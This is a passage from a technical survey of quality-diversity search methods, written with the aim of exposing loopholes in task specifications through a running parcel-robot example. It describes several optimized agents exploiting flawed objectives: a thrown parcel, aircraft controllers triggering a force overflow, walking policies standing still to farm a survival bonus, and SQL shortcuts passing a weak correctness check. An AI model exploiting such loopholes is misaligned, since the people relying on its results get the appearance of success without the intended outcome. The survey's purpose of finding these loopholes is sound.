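The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements in the descriptor. With five intervals per measurement, two measurements give 25 cells, six give 15,625 and ten give almost 10 million. A large grid takes more memory, and it also weakens competition between solutions. When cells vastly outnumber the solutions that the search can try, almost every new solution lands in an empty cell and is kept without being compared to another. Vassiliades and colleagues note that, for this reason, researchers had used MAP-Elites with only two to six measurements.

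Their version, CVT-MAP-Elites, lets the user fix the number of cells, k, regardless of the number of measurements. Before the search starts, the program scatters k centers and many more sample points at random in the behavior space. It assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centers are well spread. Each center's cell contains all behaviors closer to it than to any other center. Mathematicians call this division a centroidal Voronoi tessellation (CVT). The rest of the algorithm and the condition for a loophole's survival are unchanged.

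The drawback is that the cells become large. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, point out that a small change to an elite then rarely reaches another cell. Large cells also make it more likely that a loophole shares a cell with something better. If 10,000 equal cells divide a space of two measurements, a square cell spans 1 percent of each range. With ten measurements and the same number of cells, a cube-shaped cell spans about 40 percent of each range. The carry and the throw differ by 0.4 in contact share, so they could easily share a cell if they were alike on the other nine measurements.

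Hedayatian and Nikolaidis remove the cells altogether. They treat each solution as a lamp that lights up the behavior space around it. The brightness at a point b is

v(b) = maxₙ fₙ · exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

where fₙ and bₙ are the score and descriptor of solution n, and σ sets how far the light spreads. The Soft QD Score is the total brightness over the whole behavior space. As σ approaches zero, it becomes proportional to the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid.

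This total is hard to maximize directly, so their algorithm, SQUAD, raises a simpler lower bound. Apart from a constant, it is

Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

The first sum rewards high scores. The second runs over all pairs of solutions and penalizes those that behave alike, with γ controlling how different they must be to avoid the penalty. SQUAD also rescales measurements that have fixed limits, but the parcel example leaves out that step to keep the arithmetic simple. With γ = 0.5, the carry and the throw together total 1.15 − 0.30 = 0.85. Two identical carries total 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60, and the carry and the drag total 0.90 − 0.42 = 0.48. The throw is therefore the best choice to pair with the carry, even though it scores lower than a second carry.

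Hedayatian and Nikolaidis report that SQUAD matches leading methods on standard tests and handles long descriptors better. However, it follows slopes in both the objective and the descriptor, and the parcel objective drops abruptly to 0 whenever a run breaks the formula. SQUAD also keeps a fixed number of solutions and keeps moving them, so it doesn't permanently store the throws it finds along the way.

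### Making new candidates

The archive can keep a loophole only if the search produces it. The original MAP-Elites adds random noise to an elite's parameters. A common alternative, line variation, also takes a random step along the line between two elites. In either case, the search reaches a rare solution through a series of small changes, and each intermediate solution must itself enter the archive.

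MAP-Elites makes such chains easier to complete because it can keep poor solutions in their own cells. In Feldt's aircraft simulator, an optimizer would discard a controller that wrecked the plane by braking with a force just below the overflow point. If the descriptor included peak force, MAP-Elites could keep that controller as the best in its cell, and a small change to it might trigger the overflow.

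Random noise rarely reaches the edges of a behavior space, though. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* with a test in which each of two measurements is the sum of half the solution's parameters. A measurement reaches its maximum only if every parameter in it does. When the parameters are random, high and low values mostly cancel out. The average of 500 random parameters, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so nearly every random solution falls within 0.04 of the middle. Random noise is therefore very unlikely to find a loophole that needs many parameters to be extreme at once.

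CMA-ME learns which changes are working. It runs several small searches, called emitters, each of which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts that distribution toward the best ones. The preferred version ranks candidates that fill empty cells first, followed by those that improve an elite by the largest amount. If a batch changes nothing in the archive, the emitter restarts from a random elite. On one version of the test with 100 parameters, this version raised coverage from 15.6 to 20.9 percent. Emitters that instead pushed in a random direction through behavior space reached 28.3 percent.

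The researchers also tested the algorithms on the card game Hearthstone. Each solution was a small neural network that evaluated game positions, and the two measurements were the average number of cards in hand and the average game length. They ran each algorithm five times, with 50,000 candidates per run.

| Algorithm | Best win rate | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, an ordinary optimizer | 43.4% | 16.5% | 15,275 |
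| MAP-Elites | 48.6% | 21.2% | 30,122 |
| CMA-ME | 64.1% | 28.9% | 63,396 |

Most of the gain in QD-score over MAP-Elites came from better play within the cells, since the number of filled cells grew by only about a third. Improving play within a cell helps a loophole that starts out weak, but it also strengthens any acceptable strategy in the same cell.

Search needs more guidance when networks are larger, so PGA-MAP-Elites uses a critic, a second network from reinforcement learning that learns to predict future reward. The algorithm makes half of its new candidates by adjusting an elite in the direction that the critic predicts will raise the score, and the other half by line variation. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully tested it on four simulated walking robots with controllers of about 20,000 parameters in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022).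 Over 20 runs per task, it had a higher QD-score than every other method they compared. The critic mattered mainly early on, when it led the search to regions with high scores.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2025), in *Scaling Policy Gradient Quality-Diversity with Massive Parallelization via Behavioral Variations*, note that this critic follows only the objective. It should therefore help to find high-scoring loopholes, while finding lower-scoring ones still depends on line variation. A critic also cannot learn from an objective that stays at 0 until the first success. Training a critic is slow, and Mitsides and colleagues report that their method, which has no central critic, runs five times as fast on average as leading alternatives.

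Fontaine and Nikolaidis, in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, go further when the program can calculate how a small change in each parameter affects both the score and the measurements. Their method changes a solution θ by

θ′ = θ + |c₀|∇f + c₁∇m₁ + … + cₖ∇mₖ

where ∇f is the direction that raises the objective fastest, and ∇mⱼ is the direction that raises measurement j fastest. The coefficient of ∇f is never negative, so this part of the step always pushes the score up, while the others can push a measurement either way. The simpler version, OMG-MEGA, draws the coefficients at random. CMA-MEGA learns which mixtures improve the archive, and one variant of it uses Adam, a standard optimizer, to take the steps.

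The researchers compared coverage on three problems: the summing test with 1,000 parameters, a simulated arm with 1,000 joints that had to reach as many positions as possible, and a search for generated faces that resembled Elon Musk with short hair but varied in hair and eye color.

| Method | Summing test | Robot arm | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1.2% | 8.1% | 23.2% |
| MAP-Elites with line variation | 14.3% | 35.8% | 25.7% |
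| CMA-ME | 1.2% | 57.0% | 26.2% |
| OMG-MEGA | 92.1% | 44.1% | Not run |
| CMA-MEGA | 100% | 74.2% | 8.6% |
| CMA-MEGA with Adam | 100% | 73.8% | 30.7% |

Search with gradients solved the summing test, on which CMA-ME made little progress at this size. On the faces, the gain was small, and CMA-MEGA without Adam did much worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. The results suggest that gradients help most in reaching extreme values of the measurements. They apply only where the objective and the measurements vary smoothly, which rules out a bare pass-or-fail specification. They also push only along the chosen measurements, so they don't directly help find a loophole that differs in some other way.

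### Lucky evaluations

MAP-Elites scores each candidate from a single run. In a noisy task, the same controller can do well in one run and badly in the next. Since only a higher score can remove an elite, a lucky result tends to stay in the archive. If a throw lands in zone D one time in ten and the search tries 20 nearly identical throws, the chance that at least one lands there is 88 percent. The archive then records a score of 0.55 for a behavior that averages 0.055.

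Noise also affects descriptors. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, cite earlier work showing that MAP-Elites favors solutions whose measurements vary a lot between runs, because their copies land in many cells and make the archive look more diverse than it is. To measure this effect, they ran every stored solution another 512 times and rebuilt the archive from the median results. Across four simulated robot tasks, the original MAP-Elites had overestimated its QD-score more than any of the methods designed for noise. On a walking task, its rebuilt archive was worse than one filled with random controllers.

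Flageat and Cully found that the obvious remedy, running each candidate several times and averaging the results, often worked poorly, apparently because it rejected unreliable early solutions that could have led to better ones. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) describes a method that instead stores several solutions in each cell, so that together they indicate what is typical there. A new solution can replace any of them, whatever its score. Flageat and Cully found this method best on three of their four tasks. On the hardest, which used a four-legged robot, they got better results by rerunning the whole archive in every generation and removing solutions that had been kept because of lucky runs.

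These remedies make archives more trustworthy but can also remove solutions that exploit loopholes. If newcomers can replace any solution, a throw can lose its place even when it has the highest score. Averaging would also eliminate the unreliable throw, because its score of 0.055 is lower than the 0.40 of the carry that waits. A roboticist would welcome that, but an owner checking the specification would want to see the throw, because even one success proves that the specification allows throwing.

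## Restricting the search to behaviors that meet the specification

The parcel archive kept an idle robot because it touched the parcel less than any other robot did. That robot fails the specification, so it can't be a loophole, and storing it does little to help a search for loopholes. The examples so far have mostly used the specification as a score, so a failed run earned 0 but could still fill an empty cell. A search can also use the specification as a gate, counting a solution's difference from the others only if the solution passes.

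### Minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley added a gate to novelty search in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). They argue that the usual picture of evolution as a climb toward higher fitness misses how nature produces complexity. All successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, and evolution keeps finding new ways to meet them. Their algorithm, minimal criteria novelty search, gives a candidate x the score

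score(x) = ρ(x) if x meets the minimal criterion, and 0 otherwise

where ρ(x) is its novelty. The rest of novelty search stays the same.

In the earlier parcel example, the thrower and the robot that dropped the parcel halfway both had a novelty of 0.39, and the idle robot had 0.89. If the criterion is the full specification, the idle robot and the dropper score 0, and the thrower keeps its 0.39, which is now the highest of the three.

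The criterion can also be looser than the specification. An owner could require only that the parcel move at least a meter, which excludes idle robots but not robots that drop the parcel. A loose criterion is easier to meet at the start, but the search spends more time on behaviors that fail the specification.

A strict gate gives the search no guidance when no candidate in the population passes. Every candidate then scores 0, so selection is random until one happens to pass. Plain novelty search still favors new behaviors even then.

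### Separate populations for successes and failures

In *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2013) measured how few candidates a strict specification can leave for a search. They generated maps for a strategy game, each a grid of open tiles, blocked tiles, player bases and resources. A map was playable if open paths connected all its bases and resources. About 30,000 of a million random 64-tile maps were playable, compared with 13 of a million random 256-tile maps.

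Each run produced 100 maps per generation for 100 generations, or roughly 10,000 maps. If these were independent random maps of the larger size, about 12 percent of runs would find a playable one. Minimal criteria novelty search found a playable map in 3 of 20 runs when it made new maps mainly by splicing two parents together, which is about the rate expected from random sampling.

To address this, they keep feasible and infeasible maps in separate populations that never compete. Each feasible map is scored for novelty only against other feasible maps. One version of the method, feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS), favors infeasible maps that are closer to being feasible, while the other, feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS), favors infeasible maps that differ from one another. In both, offspring join whichever population they qualify for, so infeasible parents can produce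 feasible maps.

FINS needs a measure of how far a map is from passing. Liapis and colleagues used

d = ½ · (share of base pairs with no path between them) + ½ · (share of base–resource pairs with no path between them)

If a wall separates two bases and each of four resources lies on one side or the other, the wall disconnects the only base pair and four of the eight base–resource pairs, so d = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Opening a gap in the wall reduces d to 0.

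They also tried an "offspring boost", which lets the feasible population produce half of all children even when it is much smaller than the other population. The table gives the results for large maps with splicing. The last two columns average over the runs that found a playable map. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between two playable maps.

| Method | Runs that found a playable map, of 20 | Playable maps at the end, of 100 | Diversity |
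|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 14 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Minimal criteria novelty search | 3 | 97.7 | 0.15 |
| FI2NS | 14 | 1.1 | 0.00 |
| FI2NS with boost | 11 | 44.2 | 0.28 |
| FINS | 20 | 29.1 | 0.26 |
| FINS with boost | 20 | 48.9 | 0.36 |

The strict gate rarely found a playable map, but when it did, playable maps took over the population. Plain novelty search found them more often but then lost them, because it has no mechanism for keeping them. FINS with the boost did well at both finding and keeping playable maps, and it found its first after about 8 generations on average.

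Starvation depends on how the search makes new maps and on the population size, though. When the search used only small mutations, every method found a playable map in all 20 runs, and the strict gate produced as much diversity as boosted FINS. With splicing, a population of 500 raised the number of runs in which the strict gate found a playable map from 3 to 13.

Lehman and Stanley suggested starting the search with solutions that already meet the specification. Liapis and colleagues tried this, and every run had playable maps from the start. With splicing, however, the strict gate produced the least diverse maps of the six methods, scoring 0.34 against 0.38 to 0.43 for the others. A likely reason is that the gate rejects every failing child, including those that could have led to a different kind of playable map.

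This matters for loopholes because behaviors that satisfy a specification may form several islands, separated by behaviors that fail. The path around the flower bed is one island and the throw is another, with many missed throws in between. A search that starts from a few good carries and rejects every failure has to get from one island to the other in a single jump. FINS keeps failures but pulls them toward the nearest island, which may be the same one for all of them. FI2NS spreads its failures out, so it has a better chance of reaching a second island, but it takes longer to reach the first. Liapis and colleagues describe this contrast in a diagram but did not count islands in their experiments. Their diversity measure would also be a poor guide to the number of islands, since it treats a map and its mirror image as very different, although they play identically.

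The same split works with an archive of cells. *Talakat*, by Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, uses it in a variant of MAP-Elites that designs levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player dodges huge numbers of projectiles.

A gate can work without a behavior descriptor. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) evolves mazes together with the agents that navigate them, using a minimal criterion but no descriptor or archive. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and of successful routes through them. Similarly, the parcel robot's garden could evolve along with the robot. Eventually something would block the path in one of the gardens, and a robot that throws would be one of the few to succeed there.

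### Measuring how comfortably a run passes

FINS needs a measure of how far a failing run is from meeting the specification. Signal temporal logic provides a standard one for specifications written in temporal logic. It applies the operators "at some moment" and "at every moment" to measured quantities such as distances, and it gives each formula a robustness value as well as a true-or-false answer. The value is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin by which the run does so.

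Three rules cover the parcel example:

- The robustness of "eventually φ" (F φ) is the maximum over time of the robustness of φ, because one good moment is enough.
- The robustness of "always φ" (G φ) is the minimum over time, because the worst moment decides.
- The robustness of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the two values, because both must hold.

Let d(t) be how far inside zone D the parcel is at time t, and b(t) how far the robot is from the flower bed. Both are negative on the wrong side of the boundary. The robustness of F parcel-in-D ∧ G ¬robot-in-bed is then

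R = min( max over t of d(t), min over t of b(t) )

Suppose the robot sets the parcel down 0.8 m inside the zone, and its closest approach to the bed is 0.3 m. Then R = min(0.8, 0.3) = 0.3. Putting the parcel deeper into the zone would not change R, because the distance to the bed would still be the smaller value. A robot that delivers the parcel equally well but cuts 0.4 m into the bed gets R = −0.4.

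The negative values let a search rank behaviors that fail the specification and improve on them. The search can still be deceived, because the robot stuck at the edge of the flower bed gets a higher value than one that has learned only the first half of the path. But the value needs no hand-made measure of progress beyond the distances in the formula, and FINS could use −R directly as a distance from passing.

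If MAP-Elites uses R as the quality, each cell keeps the solution that satisfies the specification by the largest margin. Engineers usually want that, but an owner looking for loopholes may not, because it can discard solutions that only just pass. In the earlier archive, the throw held the middle cell because it was faster than the waiting carry. If the robot now throws from 0.5 m away and the parcel lands just 0.1 m inside the zone, the throw has R = 0.1. The waiting carry follows the same route as the ordinary carry and still has R = 0.3, so it replaces the throw in the cell.

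Loopholes do not always have low robustness. A stronger robot that throws from a meter away and lands the parcel 0.8 m inside the zone has R = 0.8, well above the carry. In an extreme case, Feldt's aircraft controllers would have had the largest possible margin under a specification that capped the force on the pilot, because they made that force overflow to zero. Margins therefore favor loopholes that pass easily and hide those that barely pass.

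Reversing the preference, so that each cell keeps the behavior with the smallest positive margin, would not help much, because a carry that passes one centimeter from the flower bed would then beat the throw. It seems safer to use R only to guide failures toward passing, and to rank the successes by something else.

### Diversity among nearly optimal policies

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the gate, which asks for a high enough score rather than a passed test. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train a small set of policies by solving

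maximize Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to v(πᵢ) ≥ α · v* for every policy

Here v(πᵢ) is the average reward of policy i, v* is the average reward of the best policy, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. Since v* is unknown in advance, the first policy trains on the task reward alone, and its current average reward serves as the estimate of v*.

Two policies count as different if they spend their time in different situations. In practice, DOMiNO averages a list of features over everything a policy does, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and calls the result ψᵢ. The diversity of the set grows with the squared distance from each ψᵢ to its nearest neighbor ψⱼ. This turns into a reward for every step:

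diversity reward = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where φ(s, a) holds the features of the current situation and action. The policy earns more for steps that lie in the direction in which it already differs from its closest rival. A Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight that adjusts itself during training, shifts each policy toward the task reward when it drops below α · v* and toward diversity when it is above.

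With the speed-based objective and α = 0.9, the parcel robot's threshold is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. The throw passes with 0.55 and the drag fails with 0.30. The threshold also limits the padding that filled much of the MAP-Elites archive. A carry can wait at most six seconds before its score drops below 0.54, so its contact share stays above 0.78. The throw has a contact share of 0.5, which is much farther from the ordinary carry than any waiting carry can be, so it is the best second member of the set.

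At α = 0.95, the threshold rises to 0.57, which excludes the throw. A throw that lands only one time in ten averages 0.055, below the threshold for any sensible α. The owner has to choose α before knowing how well the loophole scores. If every success scores 1 and every failure 0, the threshold becomes a required success rate. Successes are then no longer excluded for being slow, but the carries that wait are admitted again.

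Averaging over the whole run can also hide a brief trick. If the feature is whether the parcel is in the air, a throw that keeps it airborne for one second of a 45-second run differs from carrying it by only 0.02.

Zahavy and colleagues tested DOMiNO on simulated bodies that had to stand or walk. With ten policies and α = 0.9, a two-legged walker rewarded for standing learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread, and while stamping. Lowering α, which loosens the constraint, gave more diversity. They then changed the simulator, for instance by periodically cutting the signals to two joints. For each change, they gave every policy ten trial runs, picked the best policy and measured it over 40 more runs. Under small changes, the chosen policy did as well as a single policy trained on reward alone. Under large changes, it often did 1.5 to 2 times as well.

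*One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020) introduced SMERL, an earlier method that also sought many solutions to one task so that some would still work when conditions changed. SMERL always gives its policies the task reward, and adds a diversity bonus with a fixed weight only while they are above the threshold. Zahavy and colleagues compared SMERL with DOMiNO, using the same diversity reward for both. SMERL could match DOMiNO's best results but needed careful tuning, and the bonus weight that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

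With a graded task reward, neither method lacks guidance in the way that minimal criteria novelty search does, because a policy below the threshold can still follow the reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, DOMiNO would pursue diversity alone until the first success, because the first policy's value is 0, which sets the threshold to 0, and every policy meets it.

*Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (Wickman, Poudel and colleagues, 2023) drops the threshold. Its method divides policies into groups and trains a second network to guess, from the current situation alone, which group a policy belongs to. From the start of training, policies receive a bonus for being easy to recognize. On four simulated robots, the method produced behaviors about as diverse as those from other quality-diversity algorithms and needed fewer trials to reach high scores. However,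 the weight on the bonus is fixed, and Zahavy and colleagues found such weights hard to set. As they changed theirs, the results jumped from all diversity and no quality to all quality and no diversity, with little in between.

The balance is harder to keep in fast-moving environments. *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX* (León, Riccio and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that also maximizes diversity under constraints, and claims that it preserves the balance better than earlier work in such settings. DUPLEX learned several competitive driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, and León and colleagues believe it is the first method to find diverse solutions in a complex driving simulator. Driving style is an easy test, since there are many good ways to drive around a track in a racing game.

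### Policies that repel one another

In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) apply the SQUAD objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes solutions that behave alike, to reinforcement learning. They prove that each policy can be trained on this objective with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a reward that combines the task reward with a reward for moving away from similar policies. The proof requires a descriptor that adds up step by step, such as the time a foot spends on the ground.

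The exact formula had an awkward consequence. It multiplies a policy's task reward by

W = 1 − ½ Σ √(fᵢ/f) · exp(−‖b − bᵢ‖² / ℓ²)

where f and b are the policy's score and descriptor, the sum runs over the other policies, and ℓ sets how far the repulsion reaches. With three exact copies in the population, W = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the policy earns reward for doing its task badly. Training became unstable, so their algorithm, RePPO, fixes this weight at 1 and caps the push.

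RePPO has no gate during training. Hedayatian and colleagues apply one when they measure the results, discarding every policy that scores below 10 percent of the best. On the four-legged Ant they had to raise the threshold to 25 percent, because policies that stood still, with various feet on the ground, collected enough of the survival bonus to pass the lower one. Standing still to collect that bonus is close to a loophole in the reward, so a researcher looking for loopholes would have wanted to keep those policies.

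On four simulated walking tasks, they trained 32 policies at a time and compared them with 32 independently trained policies and several archive-based methods, including policy-gradient MAP-Elites. They measured performance by multiplying the average score by the effective number of distinct behaviors. RePPO ranked first on this measure in all four tasks, tying with one archive-based method in one of them. The independent policies scored well but converged on the same behavior. The archives covered more behaviors, but many of their policies performed poorly.

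In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, all 40 independently trained policies (eight in each of five repetitions) patrolled near the sea floor. In four of the five repetitions, RePPO's best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored all 40. Repeated runs of one optimizer therefore missed a better strategy. However, the descriptor recorded where in the game the agent played, so the researchers had already chosen to vary the feature that distinguished the better strategy.

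They also fine-tuned five versions each of two small language models on math problems. The descriptors were the share of Python code, the share of mathematical symbols, the use of formatting, and how often the model checked its own work. Only correct solutions counted toward the descriptors. The effective number of styles rose from 1.04 to 1.85 for one model and from 1.03 to 2.57 for the other, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. They report that the versions differed mostly in presentation rather than in problem-solving approach.

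### Archives that admit only verified solutions

Language models avoid the starvation problem if they can already solve some of the tasks. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, use this to put a strict gate on the archive itself. Their concern is that reinforcement learning makes a language model more reliable by narrowing the range of solutions it gives. Before training, they therefore run MAP-Elites separately on each of 1,000 questions that ask for a database query in the language SQL:

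1. Sample solutions from the untrained model and keep the correct ones.
2. Have a second language model label each solution's general approach, and combine the label with features of the query's structure to form the cell.
3. Pick an approach that the archive lacks, show the first model an existing solution, and ask it for a new one that uses the missing approach.
4. Check the answer. If it is correct, store it in the cell for the approach it really used, where it replaces an existing solution only if it is shorter.

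This search filled more than twice as many cells as the initial sampling. The next stage is ordinary reinforcement learning with a small extra term that trains the model to reproduce the archived solutions.

Moussa and colleagues then drew 128 answers per question and counted distinct correct strategies by comparing the structure of the queries. On test questions from BIRD, which also supplied the training questions, their model produced 9.1 strategies per question, compared with 6.2 for the best rival that solved about as many questions. On Spider, which their model had not trained on, it produced 9.4 and the strongest rival produced 5.3. Their model kept 62 percent of the untrained model's correct strategies on BIRD, while the rivals kept 34 to 39 percent.

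A third test used questions with two valid readings, such as whether "employees of a department" includes former ones. Their model's 128 answers covered both readings for 27.0 percent of the questions, compared with 14.2 percent for the strongest rival. The untrained model covered both for 37.0 percent, so the archive slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it.

The archive is only as reliable as the check that admits queries to it. A query counts as correct if it returns the same rows as a reference query on one database, and a wrong query can do that by luck. Each cell keeps the shorter solution, so a shortcut that happens to return the right rows would tend to replace a careful query. This would help an owner looking for loopholes, but here the training that follows would also teach the model to repeat the shortcut.

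## Choosing behavior descriptors by hand

Diverse search treats two solutions as different only if their behavior descriptors differ, and in most of the experiments so far a person chose the descriptor. This choice is hard when the aim is to find a loophole, because a useful descriptor has to separate the loophole from the intended solutions, and nobody has seen the loophole yet.

### Two behaviors in one cell

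An archive that keeps one elite per cell discards a solution that exploits a loophole whenever the search finds a better intended solution in the same cell. Recent papers such as *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still describe archives of this kind.

The earlier parcel archives sorted behaviors by contact share, which happened to separate throwing from carrying. An owner who had never thought of throwing could just as reasonably sort successful runs by duration, in 25-second intervals.

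| Duration | Successful behaviors, with scores | Elite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 s | None | None |
| 25 to 50 s | Carry, 40 s (0.60); throw, 45 s (0.55) | Carry |
| 50 to 75 s | Drag, 70 s (0.30) | Drag |
| 75 to 100 s | None | None |

The search discards the throw because the carry scores higher. It keeps the drag, which scores much lower than the throw, because no other behavior took that long. The owner therefore sees two harmless ways of delivering a parcel and has no reason to doubt the specification.

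Shorter intervals do not reliably keep the throw in the archive. With five-second intervals, the carry falls between 40 and 45 seconds and the throw between 45 and 50. But a carry that waits five seconds before setting off takes 45 seconds and scores 0.55, the same as the throw, so the archive keeps whichever the search found first. If the throw took 47 seconds, the waiting carry would score higher and the archive would keep it instead. Because the score depends only on duration, the archive always keeps the fastest behavior in an interval, and the carry can match any longer duration by waiting.

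*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes the same problem with a robot arm. MAP-Elites sorted the eight-jointed arm's postures by the gripper's final position on a grid of 20,000 squares. Many postures can put the gripper in the same square, but the archive kept only the one with the most equal joint angles. The researchers then damaged the arm in 14 ways and had it search the archive for a posture that would still put the gripper over a bin. It succeeded in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 percent of runs for the other two, because the archive lacked the postures that would have worked. The researchers mainly blame the descriptor, which they had chosen for its simplicity and which missed important differences between postures.

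### Descriptors that lead toward the goal

The descriptor also affects whether the search succeeds. Pugh, Soros and Stanley, in *Quality Diversity*, call a descriptor aligned if finding new behaviors tends to lead to higher scores. They give two signs of alignment: each value of the descriptor goes with a narrow range of scores, and neighboring values have similar best scores. A robot's final position in a maze shows both signs. So does duration among the successful parcel runs, where each duration has exactly one score.

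They tested the effect of alignment in three mazes, each with several routes to the goal. The small maze had one dead end around the starting point. The two larger mazes, called gauntlets, had four legs, each made of several hard mazes in a row, and a strict time limit. In the symmetric gauntlet, all the legs were about equally hard, while in the asymmetric one, some were easier.

The aligned descriptor was the robot's final position. The unaligned one was the direction it mostly faced (north, east, south or west) during each fifth of the run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A robot can produce any of them without reaching the goal. The researchers assumed that a user wanted variety in direction, so they computed every QD-score over these 1,024 cells, whichever descriptor had guided the search. They compared 15 algorithms, running each 20 times per maze, with 250,000 evaluations per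 run in the small maze and a million in the gauntlets.

In both gauntlets, every algorithm that used direction alone was significantly worse at reaching the goal than an ordinary optimizer. In the symmetric gauntlet, only one of these algorithms found any solutions, and it found two in 20 runs. Every algorithm that used final position, alone or with direction, was significantly better than the ordinary optimizer.

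The difference comes from a deceptive objective. The search scored robots by their straight-line distance to the goal, which rewards driving into dead ends. A robot can face north, then east, then north again without leaving a dead end, so searching for new directions does not push it out, and robots within each cell still compete on the misleading score. A search for new final positions eventually runs out of new places inside the dead end, and then rewards only robots that leave it.

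In the small maze, a full archive did not guarantee a high QD-score. The highest possible score was 1,024,000, and most MAP-Elites runs driven by direction reached between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs reached only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although they had filled every cell. Many of their elites were robots that drove around inside the dead end, each facing a different sequence of directions.

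Aligning the descriptor with the objective makes it harder to compare successes. Every robot that reaches the goal finishes in the same place, so an archive sorted by final position has room for only one of them. The same happens with any specification that mainly fixes how a run must end, because a run that exploits a loophole then ends the same way as the intended solution. In the small maze, the algorithms driven by final position had much lower QD-scores than the best algorithms driven by direction. The gap closed in the asymmetric gauntlet and reversed in the symmetric one, where a search that never got far found few good robots for any direction.

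An aligned descriptor helps the parcel owner get the first parcel into zone D, and an unaligned one helps tell the deliveries apart afterwards. To check for alignment, Pugh and colleagues suggest running novelty search with the candidate descriptor alone and seeing whether it beats an ordinary optimizer. No comparable test exists for whether a descriptor will tell the deliveries apart, because that depends on a loophole the owner hasn't seen.

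### Measurements that fit any task

Researchers can avoid choosing a descriptor for each task by using a generic one, which relies on information that every task provides. The simplest is the final state, which is easy to record and often aligned with the objective, but it can't distinguish carrying an object from throwing it to the same place.

Counting how often the agent visits each situation keeps more information but loses the order of events. Bacchiani's grid world required any agent that visits an "act" square to visit a "reset" square later. Suppose one path goes act, reset, act, reset, and another goes act, act, reset, reset. Both meet the requirement. A designer who wanted a reset before each new act would reject the second path, but a descriptor made of visit counts cannot distinguish the two because their counts are the same.

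Recording an agent's full sequence of actions and sensor readings preserves their order. *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* explores measures that use only these sensor and motor values. A simple way to compare two records of equal length is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. Mouret and Doncieux (2012), in *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, compared several ways of rewarding diversity on three robot tasks. A generic measure based on the Hamming distance worked at least as well as measures designed for each task. However, they judged the measures by how well evolution solved the tasks, and a measure can help evolution solve a task without distinguishing many kinds of success.

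The Hamming distance also exaggerates differences in timing. Suppose a motor alternates between two steps off and two steps on, giving the record 00110011. A robot that does the same thing two steps later produces 00001100. The records differ in six of eight positions, although the second robot has only waited. Since waiting is an easy change, a search with this measure may spend much of its effort on delayed versions of the same behavior.

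Compression can reduce the effect of delays. A compression program shortens a file by finding repeated passages, so two similar records compress well when joined together. If C(x) is the compressed size of record x, and xy is the two records joined, the normalized compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose the carry's record compresses to 400 bytes, a delayed carry's to 410, and the two joined to 430. The distance between them is 30/410, or about 0.07. If a throw's record compresses to 440 bytes, and to 700 when joined to the carry's, its distance from the carry is 300/440, or about 0.68.

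This measure gives a distance between two behaviors but no coordinates, so it suits novelty search better than it suits a grid. Comparing a new solution with an archive of 5,000 requires compressing 5,000 joined records. Random motor jitter compresses badly and so looks like new behavior, while a brief trick in a long run adds only a few bytes and barely changes the distance.

Generic descriptors also depend on what the agent senses and does. If the record from Feldt's aircraft simulator included only whether the brake was on, controllers just below and just above the overflow point would look identical. A parcel robot with no camera on the garden would not record crushed flowers.

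### Several descriptors in one search

Someone who can think of several plausible descriptors need not choose one. Doncieux and Mouret (2013), in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, tried five measures of behavioral difference on a ball-collecting robot and a six-legged walker, averaging the measures in some runs and switching between them at random in others. Using several measures in one run improved performance. Switching worked better than averaging and took less computation, because the program calculates only one measure at a time.

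Averaging might do worse because it shrinks differences that appear on only one measure. If the carry and the throw differ by 0.4 on one of five measures and match on the other four, their average difference is 0.08. When the search switches to the measure that separates them, the difference is the full 0.4. Once it switches to another measure, the two score the same, and a population without an archive may lose the throw.

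Pugh and colleagues used separate novelty scores or separate grids instead. Their best method rewarded new final positions and new sequences of directions, and made robots compete only with others that faced similar directions. It was among the best on QD-score in all three mazes, clearly leading in the asymmetric gauntlet and tying for first in the symmetric one. In the gauntlets, however, the methods that used final position alone tended to be better at reaching the goal; searching for two kinds of variety leaves less effort for each.

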